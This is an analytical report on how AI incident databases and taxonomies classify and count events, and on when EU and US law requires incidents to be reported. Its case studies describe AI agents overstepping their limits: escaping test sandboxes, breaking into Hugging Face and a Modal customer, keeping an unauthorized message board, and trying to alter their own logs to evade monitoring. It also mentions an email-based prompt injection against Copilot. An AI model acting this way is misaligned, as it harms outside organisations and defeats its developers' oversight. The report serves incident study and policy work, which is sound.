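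The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers technical causes. Annotators record what the system was for, such as recognising faces; which technique it used, such as a particular kind of neural network; and what went wrong technically. They must mark each entry as "known" or "potential", and they also save the relevant passage from the source with their reasons. In the Replit case, an outsider could mark "language model" as known but could probably give only a potential cause for the failure.

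GMF suits accidents better than deliberate misuse. If a criminal uses a voice-cloning program to deceive a bank customer, the program may have worked as its developer intended, so the annotator has no technical failure to enter. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch because the database includes many such cases.

Researchers at MIT created two further taxonomies, originally to classify risks described in the literature rather than actual events. The causal taxonomy covers whether a human or an AI system was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after deployment. The Replit deletion would probably count as an unintentional act by an AI system after deployment. The domain taxonomy sorts by subject into seven domains, which are divided into 24 subdomains.

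The causal taxonomy is harder to apply to OpenAI's July incident. The models were being tested, so "before deployment" fits reasonably well. But an annotator would also have to decide whether the break-in was intentional, and OpenAI's account of its models' behaviour changed over several weeks. The annotator could choose "other" to avoid an unfounded claim, but then anyone searching for intentional acts by AI systems would miss the case.

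Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies do less damage than several definitions. Legal duties can depend on a definition, so governments eventually have to reconcile conflicting ones. But one database can use several taxonomies to answer different questions. This argument is persuasive as long as someone applies each taxonomy to enough incidents to make the answers useful.

### The OECD's common form

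The OECD has also tried to standardise what people report. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible fields from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal on product recalls. They kept 10 that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps. The resulting 29 fields cover the event, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting, the training data, the model, the system's task, and any action taken afterwards.

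Only seven fields are compulsory: a title, a description, the link between the AI system and the incident, information about the person submitting the report, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. The date and the system's name, developer and level of autonomy are optional. Members of the public can therefore report harm from a system they cannot identify, but a company that knows which model was responsible can also leave out the system's name.

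The field that records how a system is linked to an incident is probably the most useful one for the events of 2026. The submitter can choose more than one answer from a list that includes direct cause, contributing factor, failure to act, misuse and human error. "Human error" covers an operator who configures a system incorrectly when the AI itself works as intended. In July 2026, someone at Anthropic might have selected only "human error". By September the company had evidence that its models' behaviour had also contributed, and it could have reported both causes on the form instead of choosing between "misconfiguration" and "misaligned".

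Perset and colleagues intended the framework for governments, companies and the public. As of September 2025, the OECD was still developing a way for people to submit reports to its monitor. Meanwhile, a language model filled in fields such as the country, the industry and the people affected from the top three news articles about each event. Neither the reporters nor the model would normally have access to the company's logs.

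### The Agent Incident Registry

General trackers often omit what an investigator would most want to know about an agent, such as which tools it could use and whether anyone had attacked it. *The Agent Incident Registry* describes a more specialised collection by researchers at the software company Anaconda. The collection contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. The researchers started with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, so several reports of the same event count once.

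Each record must cover the agent's role, level of autonomy and capabilities, how the event began, and what happened to any safeguard. Older trackers leave some of these details to optional taxonomies or to the prose of an entry. The curator must also provide a link and a word-for-word quotation that supports the record, and mark any detail missing from the source as unknown.

The registry separates harm that someone suffered from weaknesses that researchers demonstrated. It counts Replit's deleted database as harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, send out data even if the user never clicked on the message. The registry counts this as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer. Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involved actual harm.

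That percentage depends heavily on how events become public. Attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker account for 202 records, and 179 of those involved actual harm. The other 285 records come from researchers' demonstrations and reports of security flaws, and only five of those did. If researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of harmful events would fall even if agents did as much damage as before. The paper therefore warns against using the registry to estimate how often agents fail.

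Sources often lack the information needed to fill in compulsory fields. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not mention how any safeguard performed, and the field for access to tools is "unknown" in every record. Because these fields are compulsory, a gap shows that the source lacked the information, whereas a blank optional field could also mean that the editor had not looked for it. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, as its authors' employer sells security products for agents.

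### How much has anyone classified, and do annotators agree?

In 2024, the AI Incident Database had more than 750 incidents. Paeth and colleagues report that annotators had applied the CSET taxonomy to 214 of them (at most 29%) and the GMF taxonomy to 188 (at most 25%). Sidhu and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that nobody had applied any of the taxonomies hosted by the database to all of its incidents.

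In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, however, Mylius (2025) used a version of the language model Claude to classify every incident then in the database under the MIT taxonomies. In a separate step, the model rated the severity of harm in ten categories based on CSET's work. Mylius excluded the original reports' commentary from this step because it had contributed to wrong ratings. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents still had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Mylius called the project a proof of concept and its trends illustrative, so it does not replace the missing human classifications, but it does show that labour is no longer the main reason for low coverage.

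When the AI Incident Database considers new taxonomies, it now prefers those that people have already applied across the relevant incidents and that can, ideally, be matched with other major schemes, according to its *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025). The policy also calls for definitions clear enough to settle disputes about classification.

Full coverage would be of limited use if annotators labelled the same incident differently. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement over CSET labels but did not eliminate it, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. They give no figure for agreement between annotators. The Agent Incident Registry has no such figure either, because its second reviewer could see the first person's labels and so did not judge independently.

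The registry's curator marked 113 records, nearly a quarter of the collection, as debatable as to the AI system's role. Of the records in which an agent acted, 33% involved actual harm, though that figure could range from 27% to 42% depending on how one resolves the debatable cases.

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) measures how closely annotators agree on labels for the responses to incidents, such as investigations and court cases, rather than for the incidents themselves. Two people and a language model labelled the same records independently. The researchers compared their choices with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two annotators share by the number of distinct labels they used between them. If one chose "investigation" and "reporting" and the other chose "investigation" and "court case", they would share one label out of three and score 0.33.

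The model scored 0.76 against one person and 0.81 against the other, and its labels were identical to theirs for 48% and 55% of the records, respectively. The two people agreed with each other less than either agreed with the model. Annotators would probably agree less often about the causes of incidents than about court cases, because court cases are usually on the public record and a cause may be known only to the developer. Published figures for agreement about causes are hard to find.

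### Where would an escape or reward hacking go?

The AI Incident Database has no standard tag for escape, exfiltration or reward hacking. Its tags identify the developer, the organisation or person using the system, the harmed parties and the systems involved. Editors can add "AI agent systems" only if there is evidence, beyond a company's marketing, that the system took consequential action over several steps. How an agent got out of a test would normally appear only in the incident's description, which editors try to keep to about 500 characters.

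The guide also suggests classifying incidents as misuse, failure or security problems. Its security examples involve somebody attacking an AI system, but in July OpenAI's models were the attackers. "Failure" would fit better, because it includes systems that do something harmful contrary to their intended task. A researcher who looked only at security incidents could therefore miss one of the year's best-known break-ins, although the guide lets editors use more than one category.

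The OECD's form has no field for these events. A submitter could enter a high level of autonomy, tick a box to link the incident to the model, and explain the rest in a short answer. CSET's taxonomy would record any harm that followed an escape but not the escape itself. Reward hacking fits best in GMF, since it deals with technical causes, and the "potential" mark would suit cases where only the developer has seen the training data.

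The Agent Incident Registry comes closest to having the right categories. It uses a list of ten agent risks from OWASP, a security non-profit, and files sandbox escapes under "Unexpected Code Execution", along with other code that should not have been able to run. The "Rogue Agents" category covers harmful or deceptive behaviour outside an agent's authorised scope, but it also covers agents that an attacker operates, which may be doing exactly what the attacker wants. None of the ten categories is specifically for self-exfiltration or reward hacking.

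The registry's other fields partly make up for this. A researcher could approximate a search for unsanctioned actions by looking for records in which the agent acted and no adversary was involved. The results would include events like those at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, but they would not separate agents that crossed a barrier from agents that used an open connection. To find the escapes, the researcher would still have to read the descriptions or search them for "escape", "breakout" and whatever other words the editors had used.

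## How does loose wording distort incident databases?

Three entries in the OECD's monitor give conflicting causes for the same incidents at Anthropic. According to *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (10 August 2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot "autonomously escaped controlled testing environments". *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (23 August 2026) keeps "autonomously escaped" but leaves out Moonshot and adds an investigation by the state of Alabama. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (1 September 2026) attributes Anthropic's incidents to "misconfigured test environments".

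The September entry is right that Anthropic's models did not have to escape, but this information was already available, because Anthropic had disclosed the open connection on 30 July. The monitor's first entry on that disclosure, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), mentions the misconfiguration but still refers to "AI systems escaping test environments". Another entry dated 10 August, the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), makes the opposite mistake. It attributes OpenAI's break-in to a misconfigured test environment as well, although OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw.

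The monitor's label for the task an AI system was performing also changed. For Anthropic's incidents, it was "Other" in July and "Event/anomaly detection" in September. The September label better fits a system that detects intrusions than one that was carrying out an intrusion.

### How press wording enters the record

A language model wrote all of these summaries, each from three news articles in one of the monitor's clusters. The OECD selects the three from highly ranked outlets. An article that looks back over a summer of AI break-ins can count as a single event, even though it covers incidents at four companies. The model then has to describe them all in a few sentences, and a verb that is accurate for OpenAI ends up describing all four companies. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles report.

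The model also gives a reason for each label, and it can treat a journalist's wording as evidence. In the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026), it concludes that the system malfunctioned because the article mentions a "rogue AI agent" that escaped and hacked several companies. In another entry from the same day, the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), it identifies the system as ChatGPT, but OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, not its public chatbot. The error may come from news stories that introduce OpenAI as the company behind ChatGPT.

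A misleading summary can cause further errors because the monitor also uses summaries to find duplicates. Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the ten existing summaries with the most similar lists. A language model then checks whether any of them describes the same event. The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to record later articles as separate events.

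A database's wording can also spread to the press. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that the AI Incident Database published a blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian reported in a headline that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale, attributing the finding to a "study".

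### Errors in individual entries

Misclassification is easiest to see when an entry contradicts itself. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026), dated 31 July, describes breaches at Hugging Face and Modal but classifies the event as a hazard because "no direct harm has occurred yet". A report by the Israeli technology site CTech, citing Reuters, may explain why. It said that OpenAI had found further cases of agents getting past their intended containment, and that one source believed no agent in those cases had left the company's own network. "Hazard" may be right for those cases, but the OECD summary combined them with the earlier break-in, which had done harm.

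Something similar probably happened on 27 August. The title of the OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the incident to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but according to the entry's explanation, "no harm or incident has occurred". The explanation describes an article about a new way to run Codex unattended for days, so the article may have mentioned the break-in only as background. A researcher who searched only for incidents would miss both entries, and one who counted hazards would include a break-in that had already happened.

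The monitor also includes stories that are not about a particular event. The OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts* (2026) says that "no major AI-driven cyber incident has yet occurred". The OECD's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, Raising Dual-Use AI Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) records a product launch. Both could fit the OECD's broad definition of a hazard, but a count that includes them partly measures how often journalists write about risk.

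Duplicates are easier to count. At least eight of the monitor's entries, dated from 21 July to 27 August, mention the break-in at Hugging Face. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is the first to attribute it to OpenAI's models. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) followed four days later, and then the two entries of 28 July. Some of these add new facts, such as the attack on a Modal customer, but they all describe one event. The first entry classes the harm as disruption of critical infrastructure, while later ones class it as harm to property, so even a researcher who searched for a single type of harm could get the wrong count.

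The AI Incident Database has one record of the break-in, *Incident 1604*, with 12 reports attached. Its editors added dated notes as the story developed, so a report published in September extended the July record instead of creating a new one.

Different names for a model can also separate two accounts of one event. Two OECD entries dated 19 April concern people who used Anthropic's Mythos without permission. *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) uses the model's usual name, while *Anthropic's Claude Mitos AI Withheld Over Cybersecurity Risks and Unauthorized Access* (2026) calls it "Mitos", perhaps because of a translation. The different names may have helped to keep the entries separate, although the second also covers Anthropic's decision to withhold the model from the public.

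Merging separate events into one entry lowers the count. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Model Source Code Leak and Restricted Release* (2026) covers both an accidental leak of the source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the decision to restrict Mythos Preview, although its summary introduces the second event with the word "separately". In the 23 August entry, merging also wrongly implies that models from Meta and Anthropic took part in attacks on Hugging Face.

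The AI Incident Database did the reverse and split Anthropic's July disclosure into three records, one for each exercise. Two appear on its page for the developer, *Anthropic*, and the third on its page for the model, *Internal Anthropic research test models*, so someone who opened only the developer's page would count two. All three records carry the date of the disclosure, although the earliest incident happened in April. The record for Hugging Face carries an estimated date for the break-in itself, so a chart of incidents by month would mix disclosure dates with incident dates.

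Omissions are the hardest errors to find because there may be no entry to examine. The OECD's monitor retrieves only events that the news service has tagged with AI concepts. If an AI agent deleted a hospital rota and a newspaper called it a "software fault" without mentioning AI, the monitor would probably not retrieve the story.

Entries can also omit details they should include. The 10 August entry about four companies explains its label partly by citing attempts to "inject malware", which probably refers to the UK AI Security Institute's tests. But neither the title nor the summary mentions the institute, so a search for its name would miss the entry. Incident 1604 in the AI Incident Database lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties but leaves out Modal's customer.

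Even accurate wording can hide an event from a search. The editors' entry for Incident 1604 describes models that "operated beyond the sandbox's intended network boundaries", and does not use "escape" in its title, description or notes. The editors also do not use the word for Mythos Preview's April test, which they describe as an instruction to "circumvent" network restrictions. A search for "escape" in the editors' text would miss both genuine escapes. The same search of the OECD's summaries would return Anthropic's July incidents, which were not escapes.

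### Incidents, runs or actions

Better entries would not remove every problem, because organisations count different things. The figures that Anthropic and AISI published about their tests rank the two organisations differently depending on the unit:

| What to count | Anthropic, 30 July | AISI, 4 August | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 1 | Anthropic |
| Runs | 6 | 10 | AISI |
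| Share of runs | 0.004% (6 of 141,006) | 8.2% (10 of 122) | AISI |
| Unsanctioned actions | Not published | 19 | Unknown |
| Organisations harmed | At least 3 | None identified | Anthropic |

AISI's rate is about 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two rates measure different things. Anthropic counted runs in which a model gained unauthorised access to an organisation's systems. AISI counted runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, including attempts that failed. Anthropic might have found more than six runs using AISI's rule, and AISI's rate would be lower using Anthropic's, because the most serious attempts in AISI's tests failed.

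The run totals differ as much as the events. AISI ran one challenge and gave every agent internet access. Anthropic's 141,006 runs came from many cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model could have obtained internet access, and it did not say how many runs had a live connection. Adding thousands of runs that were sealed off from the internet would lower the incident rate even though the models were no safer.

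The choice of models also affects the overall rate. AISI tested seven models, but two took all 19 unsanctioned actions. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%), while the other five took none in the remaining 44 runs. The 8.2% figure is an average that doesn't describe any particular model, and it would have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often. Comparing models within AISI's test is fairer than comparing AISI's results with Anthropic's, although a badly configured prompt affected some of AISI's runs.

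By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, which brought its total to seven runs. It had also widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts, many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. Dividing seven by the new number of transcripts gives a rate of about 0.0000015%, nearly 3,000 times lower than in July, even though the company had found another break-in.

Retelling can also change what is being counted. AISI stated that its 19 cases were "not separate incidents" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* reported that the models had launched attacks "19 times". An editor working from that article could easily create too many records, although the AI Incident Database kept the case as a single record.

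### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

On 26 September 2026, Axios published a much larger figure. The headline of Mills's article refers to "tens of thousands of security incidents", but the first sentence describes incidents in which models "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". That category is far wider than break-ins. The examples include getting past guardrails, creating message boards, escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites, and trying to avoid monitoring.

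The total includes failed attempts. Some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating them, but the figure came from unnamed sources. The article gives no rule for what counted as one incident and no breakdown by company, and it dates the incidents only to "recent months". If an agent tried five ways out of a sandbox in a single run, a reader can't tell whether that counted as one incident or five.

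Running many tests can produce many incidents. Mills cites Anthropic's finding that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not complete any other way. A million runs of that test would produce 15,000 attempts, even if none involved a break-in at another company. Mills reports that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a total of tens of thousands of incidents is plausible.

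These numbers would be hard to compare meaningfully with those in the public databases. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Even 20,000 new cases would exceed both collections combined, but most of those cases would probably not qualify as incidents in either.

Later headlines omitted some of this detail. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (2026) has quotation marks around the number but not around "security incidents", so the vaguer part of the claim looks like an established fact. The Axios figure is reasonable evidence that companies see far more problematic behaviour than they disclose, but not that tens of thousands of breaches occurred.

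### What researchers found in the data

Mengesha and colleagues argue that researchers should define a question before they count anything. Their SORT framework combines the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe into a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For tests like AISI's, the question could be "Among test runs of AI agents that have live internet access, in how many does the agent gain unauthorised access to an outside system per year?" That wording would exclude failed attempts and sealed tests, whatever each organisation called them.

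They applied the framework to conversations in which American users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and asked how often chatbots encouraged users or failed to discourage them. They used a language model to find matching entries for 2024 and 2025 in both databases. They also estimated the real number of such conversations from OpenAI's published figures, surveys and web traffic data.

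| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching OECD entries | 8 | 77 | Up almost tenfold |
| Individual cases in those entries | 1 | 3 | Up threefold |
| Matching AI Incident Database entries | 2 | 12 | Up sixfold |
| Harm count from those 12 entries and the earlier 2 | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | Up more than 5,000-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up about 1.7-fold |
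| Estimated share of relevant conversations that were harmful | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

Removing duplicates and composite stories, which discuss a general problem instead of a particular event, left the researchers with three individual cases from the 77 OECD entries. The very large harm count came mostly from two composite entries in the AI Incident Database. One drew on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking, so a single record could outweigh all the others.

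The researchers estimated that total harm from chatbots had risen because many more people were using them, while each relevant conversation had become less likely to go badly. Someone who looked only at the number of entries would conclude instead that chatbots had become much more dangerous. The researchers had only medium confidence in their estimate, which assumes that other chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. Their simulation put the probability of growing use combined with falling harm per conversation at 59%. In 32% of simulations, the trend was too unclear to classify.

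Abraham and colleagues examined self-driving cars, where incident reports can be checked against better evidence. They took 75 incidents and 565 media reports from the AI Incident Database, covering July 2014 to February 2025, and compared them with the collision reports that companies must file in California. California also publishes how many miles the cars drive, so the researchers could tell whether any rise in collisions came from more driving or from more dangerous driving.

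The database had no incidents in 57% of months, and the average delay before a media report was 170 days. A few very late articles may account for much of that average, but it is still far longer than the OECD monitor's four-day window. Even after correcting for delays, distance driven and media attention, the researchers concluded that a statistical model alone could not determine the level of risk. They recommend that experts use such models as evidence when judging whether a type of incident is rare, spreading or persistent.

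Pooling databases does not give them equal weight. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* drew on 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor, with one media article representing each entry. The OECD's monitor supplied about 64% of all the labels, so any duplicates left in it would strongly affect a pooled result. The paper's new categories for responses to incidents made up 36.9% of labels for the AI Incident Database, 37.1% for AIAAIC and 41.9% for the OECD's monitor. The similarity is encouraging, but the labels depend partly on which article represents each entry.

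### How much of the distortion comes from wording?

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters between an event and a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, keep a record, and disclose it. The database's maintainers then have to pick up the report and decide that it fits the definition. Wording matters mostly when people decide whether AI was involved, and when maintainers sort or match reports. Media coverage and voluntary disclosure largely determine whether there is a report to sort.

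Missing disclosure probably distorts total counts more than loose wording does. Anthropic began looking for its break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the January one was not made public until September. Better terminology could not have put any of these events in a database sooner.

The self-harm study also shows how little of the problem the databases could capture. Removing duplicates and composite stories reduced the OECD's 2025 count by a factor of about 26, while the researchers estimated that there had been four million harmful conversations. This gap is not a direct measure of under-reporting, because most of those conversations would never have become news and the three individual cases involved serious harm. Mengesha and colleagues think even an inflated count is probably a reasonable minimum for most types of harm.

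Loose wording also cannot explain the whole reduction from 77 entries to three. A lawsuit may bring an old case back into the news months later, and a monitor with a four-day window may then create a new entry even if the journalist writes carefully. None of these studies isolates the effect of wording. A researcher could do so by changing only the disputed words in a set of articles, for example replacing "escaped" with "used an open connection", and running both versions through the same classification and matching software.

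For narrow questions about well-covered events, loose wording probably causes more error than missing coverage does. By late August 2026, the press had written extensively about the break-ins at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so a lack of coverage can't explain why the OECD's monitor gave the wrong cause for some of them. Anyone using the monitor's summaries to count that summer's sandbox escapes would get a wrong answer mainly because of how the summaries are worded.

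## When does the law require an AI incident to be reported?

The European Union requires companies to report only "serious incidents", and California only "critical safety incidents". Both terms are much narrower than the incident trackers' definitions. Most of the kinds of event the legal terms cover involve a death, an injury or serious damage. Nobody has shown that the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face hurt anyone, so whether OpenAI had to report it depends on how one reads a few disputed phrases.

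### What the EU counts as serious

Under Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act, an incident involving an AI system, or a malfunction of one, is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these outcomes:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
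- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the definition of a serious incident still lists the same four outcomes, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). In draft guidance, the European Commission (2025) points out that the Act never defines "incident" and creates no duty to report incidents that aren't serious. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that industry has criticised many of the definition's terms as undefined or vague.

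Two articles of the Act create duties to report. Article 55 applies to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models that can do many kinds of task. The article, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. This duty has applied since August 2025, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office could engage with companies only informally until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

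Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Under the 2024 text, they have 15 days in most cases, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that this period starts once the provider knows of the incident and has found a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

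Article 73 has had little practical effect so far. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the July amendments postponed most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it will probably apply to few systems until then. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments also put the AI Office in charge of supervising systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Office will receive the serious incident reports for them.

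### The Code of Practice adds deadlines and a category

"Without undue delay" is not a number of days. The numbers are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A signatory has to send its first report within these times:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
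| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The first report gives the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, and the company's response. A root cause analysis can follow. The company sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Digital Policy Alert records that in November 2025 the Commission published a template with matching fields.

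The five-day deadline causes a legal problem because Article 3(49) doesn't mention cybersecurity. The Code's table covers a break-in that results in stolen data, even if no one dies and no property is seriously damaged, but the Act's definition doesn't clearly cover such a case. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) adds that the Commission has issued non-binding guidance that counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

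The Code also defines a "near miss" as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the Act never uses the term. Under the Code, near misses can require a company to reassess its risks, and patterns of them belong in a report about a related serious incident, but a near miss alone doesn't require a report. The malicious code that an open-source maintainer rejected in the UK AI Security Institute's tests would therefore probably not have been reportable even if a signatory had run the tests.

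### California, New York and Illinois

California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 to companies that train the largest models. It defines a critical safety incident as any one of four things:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modification or exfiltration of them, that results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury.
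4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of several things the law lists, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading the control of its developer or user.

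The developer must notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Fischer and Presta give the limit as 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that both use the same definition as California. Both require reports to state authorities within 72 hours, so authorities there will hear of an incident sooner than California's will. They may not learn much about it, because existing state laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

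### China

Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. China's 2023 rules on generative AI mainly cover content. If a company that offers a generative AI service to the public discovers illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model and tell the authorities, whether or not anyone was hurt. Separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, give network operators only hours to report larger incidents, including those unrelated to AI.

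### How much depends on a single word

Suppose an agent copies its own weights to a rented server, and the developer has the copy deleted the next day. Everyone would agree to call this self-exfiltration. If the developer had signed the EU's Code, it would have five days to report the incident, though it is unclear whether a cybersecurity breach is enough to make an incident serious. In California, the developer would not have to report it as an exfiltration of weights, because nobody was hurt. It might have to report it as deception, but only if the agent had deceived the developer and shown a materially increased catastrophic risk.

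If the agent opens the protected file that contains its weights but copies nothing, this still counts as exfiltration under the Code, though most engineers would not call it that. The Code's glossary definition covers "access or transfer" of weights from secure storage, by the model itself or by an unauthorised person. A company could therefore truthfully tell the public that no weights had left its servers and still have to report the incident to the AI Office.

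"Loss of control" matters less in law than public debate may suggest. In California it triggers a report only if it causes death or injury, so the reporting rule doesn't require anyone to decide whether OpenAI lost control of its models in July. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that loss of control is one of the risks providers must address in the EU. However, it isn't one of the outcomes that make an incident serious there.

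The phrase "deceptive techniques" matters much more, because deception is the only kind of incident that must be reported in California even if it causes no harm. The law doesn't define the phrase. The EU's Code defines "deception" as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including when a model deliberately does badly on a test to evade oversight. A Californian regulator could use this definition but doesn't have to.

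Press wording could matter here. The Washington Post wrote that OpenAI's agents kept a "secret" message board, which would be some evidence that they were deceiving the company, while OpenAI called the board "unauthorized", which might show only that they broke a rule. Neither word would bind a court, but a company lawyer deciding whether to report would probably start from the company's own description.

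The law also requires the deception to be "against the frontier developer". Probably the clearest example of deception among the summer's incidents is the agent that used fake identities against an open-source maintainer in the UK institute's tests, but neither the maintainer nor the institute was the model's developer.

### Did California exclude OpenAI's test?

Two of KQED's statements about SB 53 do not match the text of the law. KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

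The exception for evaluations appears only in the part about deception, so a developer would have to report a test that led to somebody's death through a loss of control. Even for deception, the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the use of deception to subvert the developer's controls. OpenAI's test, ExploitGym, measured something else, and as far as Arnold and Llerena know, it was not designed to produce an attack on a real company.

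The exception better fits Anthropic's April test of Mythos Preview, because a simulated user had told the model to try to escape. But nobody had asked the model to publish its method on public websites, so the exception might not cover everything it did.

KQED was also wrong to leave out incidents without harm, because the deception part of the definition doesn't require harm. But its conclusion that OpenAI did not have to report is probably right. In their July article, Arnold and Llerena thought that the models may have deceived OpenAI, but may also simply have used every available means to complete the task. OpenAI's August finding that models had tried to alter their own message logs makes deception easier to argue. The attempts failed, but the law refers to techniques used "to subvert" monitoring, which can be read to cover failed attempts.

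The harder requirement is that the behaviour demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in did, because it caused limited financial loss and no injuries, and because almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases risk somewhat. A reasonable reply is that the law names unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of a developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents did both. But a regulator would still have to explain how this event made 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage materially more likely, and OpenAI could answer that the event only revealed an existing risk.

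### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in to the EU?

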